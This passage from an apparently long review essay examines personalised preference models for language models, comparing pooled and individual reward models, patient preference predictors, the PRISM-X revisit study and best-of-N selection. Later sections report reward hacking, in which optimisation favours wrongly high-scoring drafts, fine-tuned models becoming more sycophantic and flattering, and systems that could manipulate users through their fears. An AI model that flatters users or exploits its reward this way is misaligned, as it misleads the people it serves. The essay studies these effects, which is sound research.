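The lead of 3 to 4 points over the specialised methods is notable because the users, the language and the items were all new. But the comparison didn't include a version without the reviewers' histories, and a model could predict low stars for a book simply because most readers dislike it. When Li and colleagues changed five-star ratings in some histories to one star, the predicted interest in related items dropped sharply. This shows that the model uses the history, but not how much the history improves accuracy.

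They also sorted 200 errors by cause and attributed 48% to chance or circumstances missing from the data. In another 22%, the model identified a topic the person liked but misjudged the person's standards. For example, one reader enjoyed geek culture but hated formulaic novels. The model predicted a good rating for a young-adult bestseller, but the reader gave it one star.

### One set of preferences or many

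These results raise the question of whether a person has stable preferences at all, or a different set for each situation. A small extension of the two-level model allows for both:

w(u, c) = w̄(c) + δ(u) + ε(u, c)

Here w(u, c) is user u's weight on some quality, such as brevity, in context c. The average person's weight in that context is w̄(c), δ(u) is what is constant about the user, and ε(u, c) is what is particular to her in that context. If δ and ε vary independently, the correlation between her deviations from the average in two contexts is:

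variance of δ / (variance of δ + variance of ε)

With variances of 0.15 and 0.10, the correlation is 0.6, so predicting preferences in a new context is the same problem as with the safety warnings. If Ana's weight on brevity is 0.73 above average for cooking, the best guess is 0.44 above average for law. Suppose the average weight for law is −1, because most people want thorough legal answers. Her predicted weight is then −0.56, so she wants a long answer, though less strongly than most people do. If ε accounted for all the variation, her cooking answers would not help predict her weight for law, and the average for law would be the best prediction.

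The Amazon results suggest that one δ per person is too simple, because electronics reviews predicted kitchen ratings far better than book reviews did. A developer would need a correlation for each pair of domains, estimated from people active in both, but Zhang and colleagues found that many pairs share few customers. For AI responses, *PRISM-X* has evidence on a topic absent from training and on stability over two years, which the next section discusses.

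One way to keep only the preferences that stay constant across tasks is to write a summary of them. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) used summaries of people's behaviour in a recommender system to personalise dialogue, and summaries of their dialogue to personalise recommendations. The summaries transferred better than every other method tested.

### Patients who can no longer speak

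Predictions for a new situation matter most when the person can't correct them. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Many doctors and ethicists hold that relatives should choose what the patient would have chosen, but *Research Advance Directives* cites a systematic review in which relatives mispredicted the patient's choice in a third of cases.

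In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using a large survey to predict patients' treatment preferences. Their predictor would assume that a patient wants what respondents of similar age, gender and background usually choose. Critics objected that a person's treatment should follow from her own values and reasons, even if people like her mostly choose the same thing. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed fine-tuning a language model on material from the patient herself, such as e-mails, health records and answers to questionnaires. One version would start from a model trained on population data and adapt it to each patient.

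The safety-warning example shows the difficulty with this plan. Few people write e-mails about whether they would prefer tube feeding to death, so the model would have to predict that choice from its correlations with whatever their writing does reveal. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* poses a dilemma for these predictors. In one version, if a patient wrote down what she wanted, her family can read it, and if she wrote nothing relevant, the model has little to learn from. The case for a predictor therefore depends on patients whose records are relevant to the choice but don't settle it.

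Evidence on accuracy is thin. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues had not yet completed their own prototype when they wrote *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They cite another group's prototype, built with somewhat different methods, which was up to 70.6% accurate. That is about 4 percentage points above the published estimates for relatives, who predicted correctly two-thirds of the time in the systematic review. Two of the prototype's developers had earlier criticised the proposal.

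Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can fully check such predictions. The patient can't be asked, and someone who recovers may no longer want what she wanted before. They propose testing predictors on healthy people's answers to hypothetical cases, but those answers can change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' end-of-life wishes stayed the same but about 30% changed unpredictably. If each change reversed a choice between two treatments, a model that reproduced everyone's earlier answers would predict their later wishes correctly only about 70% of the time.

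Another objection is that a language model's answer can depend on how politely someone phrases the question. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives are also sensitive to framing, and that testing can reduce the effect in models. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, suggests the simpler remedy of giving people very strong incentives to write advance directives.

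One response to the 2024 proposal combines prediction with asking the person directly. The model would draft an advance directive while she is still well, and she would correct and approve it. Her corrections would show her preferences on the choices that her e-mails and records never covered.

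## Testing whether the individual part of the model helps

A model that adapts to each user combines a part learned from all users with a part fitted to one person, and its overall accuracy doesn't show how much each part contributes. Researchers can find out by comparing the model with a pooled one built on the same embeddings, replacing each user's fitted model with another user's, planting a known preference in the data to see whether the method finds it, and measuring how consistently people choose.

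### Comparing with a pooled model

The pooled model needs the same embeddings, training pairs and careful tuning as the personal model, because a weak baseline makes any personal model look good. The comparison is easy with Reward Basis Decomposition, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, because setting every personal deviation δ_u to zero leaves an otherwise identical pooled model.

When they did this for 200 Community Alignment users, accuracy changed by 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across runs. The shared part alone was about 3 points more accurate than the pretrained reward model that supplied the embeddings. The users' data therefore improved accuracy only through what the users had in common.

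Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the penalty on personal deviations had kept those deviations near zero. They tried nine penalty strengths, including no penalty, and the personal part made no measurable difference at any of them. It also didn't help the users with the most data (141 people with at least 200 pairs each, and 37 with at least 250).

They then tested unseen users by fitting the shared part to 140 people, freezing it, and fitting only δ_u for each of 60 others. The last column gives the difference in percentage points and its standard deviation over three runs.

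| Pairs from each unseen user | Shared part only | With a personal part | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adapting to five pairs lowered the score by 1.2 points, which is within the variation between runs. Adaptation did not help at any number of pairs. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the early losses to the personal part fitting noise when it has few answers. Unlike MAML, their training doesn't rehearse adaptation, which may be why MRM gained 0.7 points on PRISM instead of losing points.

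### Swapping one user's model for another's

A personal model can beat a pooled one just because it has extra parameters or a better training method. To rule this out, a researcher can score each user's held-out pairs with the model fitted to another user chosen at random, the same kind of control that Byrne and colleagues used.

On the synthetic data of Eldagla and colleagues, a user's own model was 40 points more accurate than another user's, but on PRISM and Community Alignment the difference was about zero.

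A personal model needs to be more accurate than the pooled model, not just more accurate than a stranger's model, to be worth using. Suppose 80% of users are like Ana, 20% are like Ben, and the two types disagree on every pair. Suppose also that each user's own model is always right. A random stranger shares the user's taste with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so strangers' models are right 68% of the time. The pooled model predicts the majority's choice and is right 80% of the time. The user's own model is therefore 32 points better than a stranger's but only 20 points better than the pooled one. If the user's answers were noisy, their own model could be more accurate than a stranger's and still less accurate than the pooled model.

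Researchers can also swap whole groups. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a shared model to each. One half's model was right on 67.0% of the other half's held-out pairs, compared with 67.2% for the other half's own model. About 470 people were enough for this kind of model to learn almost everything it could about the preferences the rest shared.

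### Planting a preference

A method may find nothing because it can't detect differences that exist. Researchers can test for this by adding a known preference and checking whether the method detects it.

In one run on Eldagla and colleagues' 60 simulated users, a single model for all users reached 52% accuracy and each user's own model reached 91%. The method can therefore find individual preferences when they are strong and consistent.

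They also planted preferences in real data. In PRISM's embeddings, they removed whatever preference people had along one chosen direction and divided the users into two groups with opposite preferences along it. The planted signal was half as large as the median difference between two responses. With 15 pairs per user, test accuracy rose from 54% without the signal to 83% with it. Fitting each user separately gave 88%, and fitting one direction to everyone gave 57%. The results were nearly the same whether the direction was random or represented a quality such as confidence or fluency.

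So fifteen pairs per person are enough to find a strong, simple preference. Weaker ones might still go unnoticed, since the smallest planted signal was half the size of a typical difference. The control also plants the preference in the embedding, in the form the method looks for. If the embedding leaves out something users care about, the method will miss it and the control won't show this. Even among the simulated users, the method matched only about half to their own planted preference rather than someone else's.

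### How consistent people are

A person's own inconsistency limits how well any model can predict their choices. In the *PRISM-X* experiment, Kirk and colleagues had participants talk to four models, rate each conversation from 0 to 100 and then rank the four. The highest-rated conversation was also ranked first only 68.8% of the time.

Kendall's τ measures how closely a participant's ratings agree with their rankings. It is the number of pairs that the two put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The average τ was 0.57, so a participant's ratings and rankings agreed on (1 + 0.57) / 2 = 78.5% of pairs on average, counting ties as half.

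This gives a rough ceiling. Suppose each judgement matches the person's true preference with probability q, and the errors are independent. The two judgements agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.785, so q ≈ 0.88

A model that knew everyone's true preferences would then score about 88%, not 100%. These participants gave both judgements in one sitting, so the ceiling is probably lower for choices made weeks apart. The gap between 88% and the pooled model's 64% on PRISM also overstates how much personal models could add, because a better shared model could close part of it.

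Wrong labels also shrink the measured gap between two models. If a share ε of the test labels is wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the models' mistakes, then:

measured accuracy = ε + (1 − 2ε) × true accuracy

With ε = 0.12, a true gain of 1 point appears as a gain of 0.76 points.

People's behaviour agrees even less with their reported preferences. Kirk and colleagues recorded which model each participant spoke to first and how much they wrote to each. These signals matched the favourite from the explicit measures only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A system that learns from engagement may therefore learn something other than preference.

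### Separating differences from noise

Eldagla and colleagues tested on 15,754 held-out PRISM pairs. For a model that is right 65% of the time, the standard error is:

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 15,754) = 0.38 percentage points

Comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference. If they disagree on 10% of pairs, the standard error of a small difference is about √(0.10 / 15,754) = 0.25 points, so a gain of half a point is just detectable. Both figures are optimistic because pairs from the same person are related. Resampling whole users instead of single pairs gives a fairer estimate of the error.

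For a single user with 15 test pairs, the standard error of a model's accuracy is 12 percentage points. If a personal and a pooled model disagree on a fifth of her pairs, confirming that the personal model is 5 points more accurate for her takes about 320 test pairs.

Noise this large can make some users look badly served when none are. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 65% for every user, and each user has 15 test pairs. The lowest-scoring tenth of users will still average about 43% by chance. With 10 test pairs each, they will average about 37%. Cai and colleagues report 37.9% for MRM's worst-served tenth of unseen PRISM users. Chance could produce nearly the same figure, so a score below 50% may not mean that the model gets these users' preferences backwards. A better test would identify the low scorers using half of each user's test pairs, then score them on the other half. If chance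 caused the low scores, their average on the second half would return to about 65%.

The same problem affects attempts to rank models for each person. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 language models separately for 115 Chatbot Arena users who had each voted at least 25 times. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the ranking from everyone's votes was 0.43 under Elo, the rating system used in chess, and 0.04 under the Bradley–Terry model. They conclude that aggregate rankings fail to capture most users' preferences.

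Much of this could be noise. The users posed 59 different queries on average, so each model appeared roughly six times per user, and a win rate from six comparisons has a standard error of about 20 points. Suppose the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. Even if all users had identical tastes, the expected correlation would be only about:

0.15 / √(0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.6

Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry gives a lower figure because it is more sensitive to individual preferences. It is also more sensitive to noise. A model that wins all of its few comparisons gets an infinite Bradley–Terry score, whereas Elo starts every model at the same rating and moves it a little with each vote. To separate taste from noise, a researcher could rank the models using half of a user's votes, then again using the other half. If the two rankings disagree with each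 other as much as they disagree with everyone else's, they are not evidence of that user's own taste.

### The correction to LoRe

Bose and colleagues reported much larger gains for LoRe on real people than later work has found. The table compares the accuracy they reported on unseen users with what Cai and colleagues got when they ran the same methods.

| Data | Pooled, as published | LoRe, as published | Pooled, re-run | LoRe, re-run |
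|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 61.0% | 71.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| Reddit TLDR | 60.0% | 66.2% | 67.8% | 68.6% |

On PRISM, LoRe led the pooled model by ten points in the original but trailed it by one in the re-run. On Reddit TLDR, LoRe did slightly better in the re-run than in the original, but its lead shrank from 6.2 points to 0.8 because the pooled model improved by 7.8.

Eldagla and colleagues trace their failure to reproduce LoRe's accuracy to the formatting error in its released code, which put stray brackets around rejected responses. They report that Bose and colleagues confirmed this in private correspondence. LoRe can also pull its base functions towards the direction that the pretrained reward model uses for scoring, but Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code loaded that model without its scoring layer and used one column of an unrelated internal matrix instead.

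MRM's experiments follow LoRe's choice of datasets and division of users, so they might share the formatting error. Cai and colleagues do not describe how they formatted the responses, but their results show no sign of the error. If the brackets revealed the answer, the pooled model should also have scored close to 98%. It scored 64.2%, similar to the 63.3% that the shared part of Reward Basis Decomposition reached on corrected PRISM data. These accuracies don't completely rule out the error, because LoRe's affected figure was 71%, also far below 98%. A milder leak is possible, but it would have to be one that did not help LoRe in the re-run.

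### Asking the same people two years later

The tests so far predict choices that people made in the past. *PRISM-X* measured whether people prefer new responses from a model trained on their own earlier ratings. Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM's participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each of them talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available language model.
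- To make the pooled model, they fine-tuned the generic one on all of PRISM's preference pairs with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on such pairs without a separate reward model.
- The individual model had similar training, but each participant also had ten learned vectors that the system placed before the prompt. These vectors were a personal mix of components that all participants shared, much like user weights on base reward functions.
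- The prompted model was a generic one with a written profile of the participant in its instructions. The profile contained either demographic facts alone or those facts with a summary, written by GPT-4o, of the participant's earlier conversations and ratings.

Each participant went through four rounds on different subjects. In each round, they wrote one prompt, saw a response from each of the four models and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, rated and ranked them, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. The table shows ratings on a 100-point scale and prices relative to the generic model.

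| Model | First choice | Rating | Weekly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Pooled fine-tuning provided about three-quarters of the individual model's gain in ratings. The remaining gap of 1.46 points was statistically significant (p = 0.035 after correction for multiple tests). The gap in first choices was borderline, with p = 0.045 before correction and 0.054 after. When participants ranked the models after the full conversations, the individual and pooled models did not differ significantly.

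The pooled model clearly beat the generic one, even though it was trained on people who want contradictory things. Its advantage also held for emotional wellbeing, a subject that PRISM had not covered. Relative to the generic model, the fine-tuned models did no worse there than on familiar subjects, so what they had learned carried over to a new topic.

The individual model was trained on ratings from all 530 participants, so all of them were seen users. For an unseen user, the model uses a general set of vectors that is the same for everyone, so the 1.46-point gap doesn't measure how much a new user would gain. The gap may not reflect individual taste either, because the individual and pooled models had different training objectives, and no participant talked to the individual model with another person's vectors. On the other hand, the gap might have been larger if the ratings had been more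 recent, since there was a long delay before the test.

Participants also picked the response that felt most personalised to them, which was the one they liked best in 79.4% of rounds. The pooled model, which had no information about them, felt more personalised than the prompted model, which had their profile. A response that feels personalised is therefore poor evidence that the model has information about the user.

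The prompted model's low scores may not generalise to the strongest current systems. Kirk and colleagues used small open models with prompts they had not optimised, and they expect prompting to work better with frontier models.

### Length and flattery

Part of the fine-tuned models' advantage came from writing more. Their first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters made the odds that a participant would choose a response 1.57 times as high.

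Length alone would therefore multiply the fine-tuned models' odds by 1.57^0.49 = 1.25 relative to the generic model. The observed figures were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the individual one. For the prompted model, length alone would multiply the odds by 1.57^(−0.44) = 0.82, and the observed figure was 0.80. These estimates are rough because better responses may also happen to be longer, but they suggest that length explains nearly all of the prompted model's disadvantage and most of the pooled model's advantage.

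When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the individual model kept a significant advantage over the generic one on every measure, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. They take this as a sign that individual tailoring helps in ways other than making the text longer.

A language model also scored the responses on a scale from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (such as claiming shared experiences) by 0.63, and specificity by 0.46. Participants gave higher ratings for all three, even after an adjustment for length. Specificity raised ratings most, but each extra point of sycophancy still added 2.25 points to a conversation's rating. The experiment measured preferences within a single session, so it can't show whether the more flattering models would serve people well over months.

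### Whether preferences last

Two-year-old ratings would be of little use if tastes changed quickly. In 2023 the participants each wrote a short statement of how they wanted AI to behave. When Kirk and colleagues showed them their statements again, 92.0% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Just under half edited the text, usually only slightly. Over the same period, the share who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. The only theme that became significantly more common in the statements was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42.2% to 49.8%.

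Agreeing with an old statement is easier than making the same choices again, so this is evidence more about people's general principles than about their preferences between particular responses. Someone with steady views on honesty can still choose differently between two similar paragraphs on different days.

Participants also rated how useful and comfortable they found various ways of personalising a system, and how much control each would leave them. Methods that rely on what people deliberately tell the system averaged 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences without asking. People were most willing to state preferences or rate responses, and least willing to have a system use their physiological responses or psychological characteristics. They found chat history useful but felt it gave them less control. The individual model learned from ratings, which is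 one of the methods they liked most.

### Simulated participants

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, playing each participant. The prompt included the participant's demographics, statement of preferences and description of their values. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them. The table shows how well each version matched the real person's ranking.

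| Source of the ranking | Same favourite | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 0 |
| Simulated participant, own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| Simulated participant, real conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

Across the whole population, the models' overall scores from simulated and human rankings had a correlation of at least 0.98. But the version of the simulation that was given the real conversations put the pooled model ahead of the individual one, reversing the small difference between them in the human rankings. Simulated users can thus show that fine-tuning beats no fine-tuning, but they are unreliable for judging whether the individual part helps.

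The simulated participants were also easily swayed by the order of the options. After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first-listed model best 44.9% of the time and the last-listed one 7.2% of the time. For people, the figures were 24.1% and 28.6%. Simulated participants mostly chose familiar policy debates such as remote work, while only real people raised abortion, immigration or recent news. The simulated participants' conversations were also much more alike than those of real people.

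Simulated users also repeated their own profiles more than humans did, averaging 3.62 against 1.36 on a 10-point scale for restating demographic details and stated preferences. This matters for tests of personalisation because a model can easily adapt to a user who keeps saying who she is. Kirk and colleagues note that researchers have since built more advanced simulators, so these results describe a common and fairly simple method, not the best one available.

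### Why simulated users gain more than real ones

Adaptation raised accuracy by about 25 points for UF-P-2's simulated users, who disagree on every pair, but by about one point or less in the best-controlled tests on real people. Several explanations could account for this difference, and more than one may be true.

Real people may have given too little data for the individual part of the model to help. In the experiments of Cai and colleagues, accuracy on unseen users rose steadily as they supplied more examples. However, 15 pairs per person were enough to recover the planted preferences, and real users with more than 200 pairs gained nothing. If a user picks the warmer of two responses 70% of the time instead of 50%, about 25 pairs are enough to show it, but if she picks it 55% of the time, it takes about 400. Weaker preferences need more data and improve predictions less, so more answers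 per person would probably bring several small gains rather than one large one.

Noisy labels are certainly part of the explanation, because many simulated users follow a formula exactly and real people do not. But noise like that in *PRISM-X* would shrink a measured gain by only about a quarter, too little to explain a drop from 25 points to one. Noise in the support answers has a larger effect. In the earlier example of a user who is 80% predictable, each answer carried at most 0.28 bits, so a model would need three or four times as many answers as it would without noise. That could limit the gain for newcomers with five answers, but it doesn't explain the null result for people with hundreds.

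Kirk and colleagues suggest that a user's prompts may reveal that user's preferences. If people who ask about recipes tend to want short replies and people who ask about eviction want long ones, a pooled model can learn both patterns without knowing who is asking. In PersonalLLM, a simulated user's weights are unrelated to the prompts, so a pooled model can't infer preferences this way.

If this were the main explanation, personal models should gain more when people judge material that others wrote. The evidence is mixed. MRM's gain was slightly larger on Reddit TLDR (1.2 points), where the annotators did not write the posts, than on PRISM (0.7 points). But on Community Alignment, where researchers wrote many of the prompts, the personal part added nothing.

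The models may also be the wrong kind. Reward Basis Decomposition and most of the methods that Cai and colleagues compared read responses through embeddings from a reward model trained on pooled judgements. Training on pooled judgements need not preserve the qualities on which people disagree, and the planted preferences could not reveal such a loss because they were already in the embedding. The individual model in *PRISM-X* adapted a language model instead and showed a small gain. But Cai and colleagues also tested SynthesizeMe, which reads the text itself and writes a persona for each user, and with fine-tuning it reached 64.4% on PRISM, the same as the pooled model.

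The remaining possibility is that people have few lasting differences in their preferences among the responses in these datasets. The stranger test supports this, as does the finding that a shared model fitted to one half of the Community Alignment users predicted the other half's choices almost as well as a model fitted to that other half. The participants' stable statements count against it, though people can hold lasting views that never affect their choices between two similar replies.

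The data may also give people few chances to show their differences. The models that wrote PRISM's responses were told to stay under 50 words, so the data can reveal little about who prefers long or short answers. UF-P-2, by contrast, contains only disputed pairs. If a personal model gains 25 points on disputed pairs and nothing on the others, and 4% of real pairs are disputed in that way, its overall gain is one point.

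An experiment could separate some of these explanations by having several hundred people judge the same varied set of pairs twice, a few weeks apart, and measuring how much more often people agree with their own earlier choices than with other people's. If the two judgements are independent, this difference equals twice the variance, across people, in the probability of choosing a given response. For example, if people repeat their own choice 80% of the time and match someone else's 65% of the time, the variance is 0.075, which leaves a good deal for a personal model to learn. If both rates are 65%, a personal model has nothing to learn about those pairs, however many answers each person gives.

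## Using predicted preferences to steer a language model

A predicted preference affects the user only when a system uses it to write or choose a response. Every way of doing this favours responses with high predicted scores, and some of those scores are high by mistake.

### From a score to a response

In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N drafts, the reward model scores them, and the system shows the user the highest-scoring one. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this needs no extra training and works with almost any model. The drawback is that the system writes N drafts to deliver one.

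RLHF does the extra computation during training, after which the language model writes a single response as it normally would. A separate training run for each person would be too expensive, so a developer can train one model for many users and add a user vector or a written description of the user to its input. A description can also go in the prompt of a model without this training. In *PRISM-X*, each person's learned vectors took up the space of ten tokens (words or parts of words), while the written profiles averaged 175 tokens, or 581 when they included a summary of the person's conversations.

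### How selection magnifies errors

Suppose Ana asks how to contest an eviction. She has usually picked short replies, so her personal reward model simply scores brevity. The language model writes three kinds of draft:

| Draft | Share of drafts | Predicted score | True value to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and complete | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Short and complete | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| One line that omits the legal deadline | 5% | 2 | −1 |

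The system shows her a one-liner whenever the N drafts include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95^N.

| Drafts (N) | Chance of showing the one-liner | Average predicted score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 56% | 1.55 | −0.13 |
| 32 | 81% | 1.81 | −0.61 |

The reward model scores 95% of drafts correctly, yet Ana is worse off with 16 drafts than with one. The predicted score rises with the number of drafts, so a developer who watches only that score would think the results were improving.

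*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the general rule that best-of-N multiplies each draft's probability by a factor proportional to U^(N−1), where U is the share of drafts that score below it. With N = 16, this factor is about 28,000 times larger for a draft at the 99th percentile than for a median one. Any fault that is common among the highest-scoring drafts therefore becomes common in what users see.

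Training on the predicted reward has a similar effect, which grows with β, the strength of optimization in RLHF. In Ana's example, setting β to 0.5 raises the average true value from 0.15 to 0.16. With β = 2, the one-liner's share grows from 5% to 55% and the average true value falls to −0.25.

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in 2023. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They found that the gain in true reward is roughly proportional to:

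√(min{log M, K})

Optimizing a language model against a reward model adds nothing or does harm beyond K ≈ log M. Here M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original, which measures how far optimization has moved it. In a test of this formula, a large reward model stood in for people, and smaller ones were trained on up to 300,000 of its choices. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

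For best-of-N, K is about ln N − 1 when N is large, so the number of drafts, N, can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. A developer with thousands of comparisons from other users and twenty from Ana should therefore optimize the shared part of Ana's reward model much harder than the personal part. The constant of proportionality depends on how well the comparisons carry over to new prompts, so the formula alone doesn't determine N.

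Averaging several reward models reduces this kind of error but does not eliminate it, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). The paper recommends pessimism, which means lowering a draft's score when there is reason to doubt that score. If a system took 1.5 points off Ana's one-liner because it was unlike anything she had judged, the short, complete answer would score highest.

### Why personal selection failed to improve with more drafts

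Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, measured what best-of-N adds when both the drafts and the selection are personal. A language model read examples of a user's past writing and wrote up to 30 drafts of a new text, such as a scholarly title or a product review. A reward model then picked one. Zhang and He measured each draft's true quality by its word overlap with the text that the user had actually written. They show that the average quality of the chosen draft is approximately:

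μ + ρ × σ × c × √(ln N)

Here μ is the average quality of a draft, σ is the spread in quality, c is a constant close to √2, and ρ is the correlation between predicted and true quality. A perfect selector has ρ = 1. If ρ is 0, extra drafts add nothing, and if it is negative, they make the result worse. Even when ρ is positive, going from 5 drafts to 30 multiplies the gain by only 1.45.

When choosing among drafts of scholarly titles, a pooled reward model did no better than picking at random. On 46% of the requests, its scores correlated negatively with quality, so it tended to pick worse drafts. If the correlation were −0.4 on those requests and +0.4 on the others, the average would be 0.54 × 0.4 − 0.46 × 0.4 = 0.03, which is close to zero.

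On product reviews, reward models trained separately for each user did worse than the pooled model. Their average correlation was slightly higher (0.43 versus 0.40), but for a quarter of users the personal model gave nearly the same score to every draft and so provided no useful signal. The pooled model did not have this problem for any user.

Zhang and He kept a separate model for each user but had it predict a variance v along with each score s. For a draft of true quality y, the loss is:

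½ ln v + (y − s)² / (2v)

The training signal for the score is its error divided by the variance v, so for the same error, an example with a variance of 4 moves the score a quarter as far as one with a variance of 1. Examples that the model can't predict get a high variance and do little to distort the scores. An added term in the loss trains the model to rank the best drafts correctly. Across the five tasks, the share of users with a near-constant model fell from 15% to zero, and the share of requests with a negative correlation fell from 25% to 6%. With 30 drafts, the new models closed between 51% and 84% of the gap to perfect selection.

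Zhang and He chose the 20 or 30 people with the longest histories for each task and trained on 80% of each person's data. They make no claims about new users. Their main comparison also lacks a pooled model with a learned variance, so part of the gain may come from the better loss rather than from personal data. Matching a person's writing style is a different task from predicting which reply she would prefer.

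### Rewards that pay for the same answer everywhere

A reward model can contain accurate information about individuals that training fails to use. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied language models that recommend products. The reward came from a collaborative-filtering model, which uses other customers' behaviour to predict what a person will want.

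On Amazon beauty products, training on this reward reduced the variety of the recommender's first choices. Across 15,750 users, it ranked 1,317 different products first before this training and 837 after. The share of users whose next purchase was in their top ten hardly changed (8.5% before, 8.4% after), so the usual accuracy measure did not reveal the problem. The collaborative-filtering model did distinguish between users, since it put 3,407 different products first when it ranked the products directly.

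To find the cause, Li and colleagues split each score into two parts:

score(user, product) = average score of the product + this user's deviation from it

Suppose a shampoo averages 5 and a face cream averages 2. One user scores the shampoo 4.5 and the cream 4, so her deviations are −0.5 and +2. Her full scores favour the shampoo, even though she likes the cream much more than most users do. Since the shampoo earns a high reward with nearly everyone, training can raise the total reward by making the model recommend it to everyone. When Li and colleagues trained on the averages alone, the model ranked only 32 different products first. Training on the deviations alone raised that number to 1,830, while the share of users whose next purchase was in the top ten fell slightly, to 8.1%.

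The split resembles the division of a preference model into population and personal parts, but the remedy does not carry over directly. For AI responses, the population part has provided most of the measured benefit, and it includes qualities such as correctness that nearly everyone wants. A developer who subtracted it would reward only what is unusual about each person's preferences. It is safer to train on the full reward and check whether responses to different users still differ where their preferences do.

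### The case for individual preferences

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a pooled reward serves an average user who may not exist. For example, if five independent questions of taste each split people 60 to 40, only about 8% of people (0.6⁵) agree with the majority on all five.

She also cites Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result that no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. She concedes that it doesn't apply directly to reward models but uses it to argue that every way of combining preferences involves a choice of values.

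Her boldest claim is that personalization helps people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. Current methods don't achieve this. Adapting to five answers can lower accuracy, and on the PrimeX opinion survey it hurt predictions for people who held the majority view. She cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, the benchmark that supplied some of Zhang and He's tasks, but those tasks test whether a model can write like a particular user.

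Critics say that a separate model for each of billions of users would be too expensive. Gârbacea replies that developers can store a small set of added parameters for each person, and that one system serves thousands of these sets on a single graphics processor. This answers the objection about computing, but the shortage of data is harder to overcome, because most users will never give enough answers to support much adaptation.

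A model that learns someone's opinions may repeat them back. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on messages written to invite agreement, and counted how often the models endorsed a claim that called for correction or challenge. Placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised this rate by 7 percentage points. Conversations from a different person also raised it, so information about the user isn't the only cause. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that personal context made models acting as advisers more willing to challenge users, but less so for models acting as social peers.

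Gârbacea replies that pooled models narrow opinion as well, citing a study in which heavy use of language models raised the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by nearly 70%. A pooled model is therefore not a safe default here. She proposes to maximise preference satisfaction subject to a minimum diversity of viewpoints, though someone still has to decide what that minimum should be.

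**Manipulation.** A system that knows a person's fears and habits could use them to persuade that person, or gradually shift their preferences towards whatever is profitable. Gârbacea replies that a single model for everyone also manipulates people, by making them more alike. This is her weakest reply, because a pooled model can't target one person's vulnerabilities. The evidence on how well targeting works is mixed. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026) cites one study in which personalized political arguments were only slightly more persuasive, and another in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles had significantly more influence.

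Preferences that look harmless can reveal a person's politics, health or income. To protect privacy, Gârbacea recommends collecting only necessary data and using methods that learn without gathering everyone's data in one place.

People may choose responses that are bad for them, as *PRISM-X* suggested when its participants rewarded flattery. A system that satisfies people's current tastes too well may also remove the friction that leads them to revise those tastes. Gârbacea replies that people have preferences about their preferences, such as not wanting to live in a filter bubble, and that a system can learn these too. Choices between two responses rarely reveal such preferences, so a developer would have to ask about them. The same objection applies to pooled models, which also learn from what people pick in the moment.

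### Five days of personal advice

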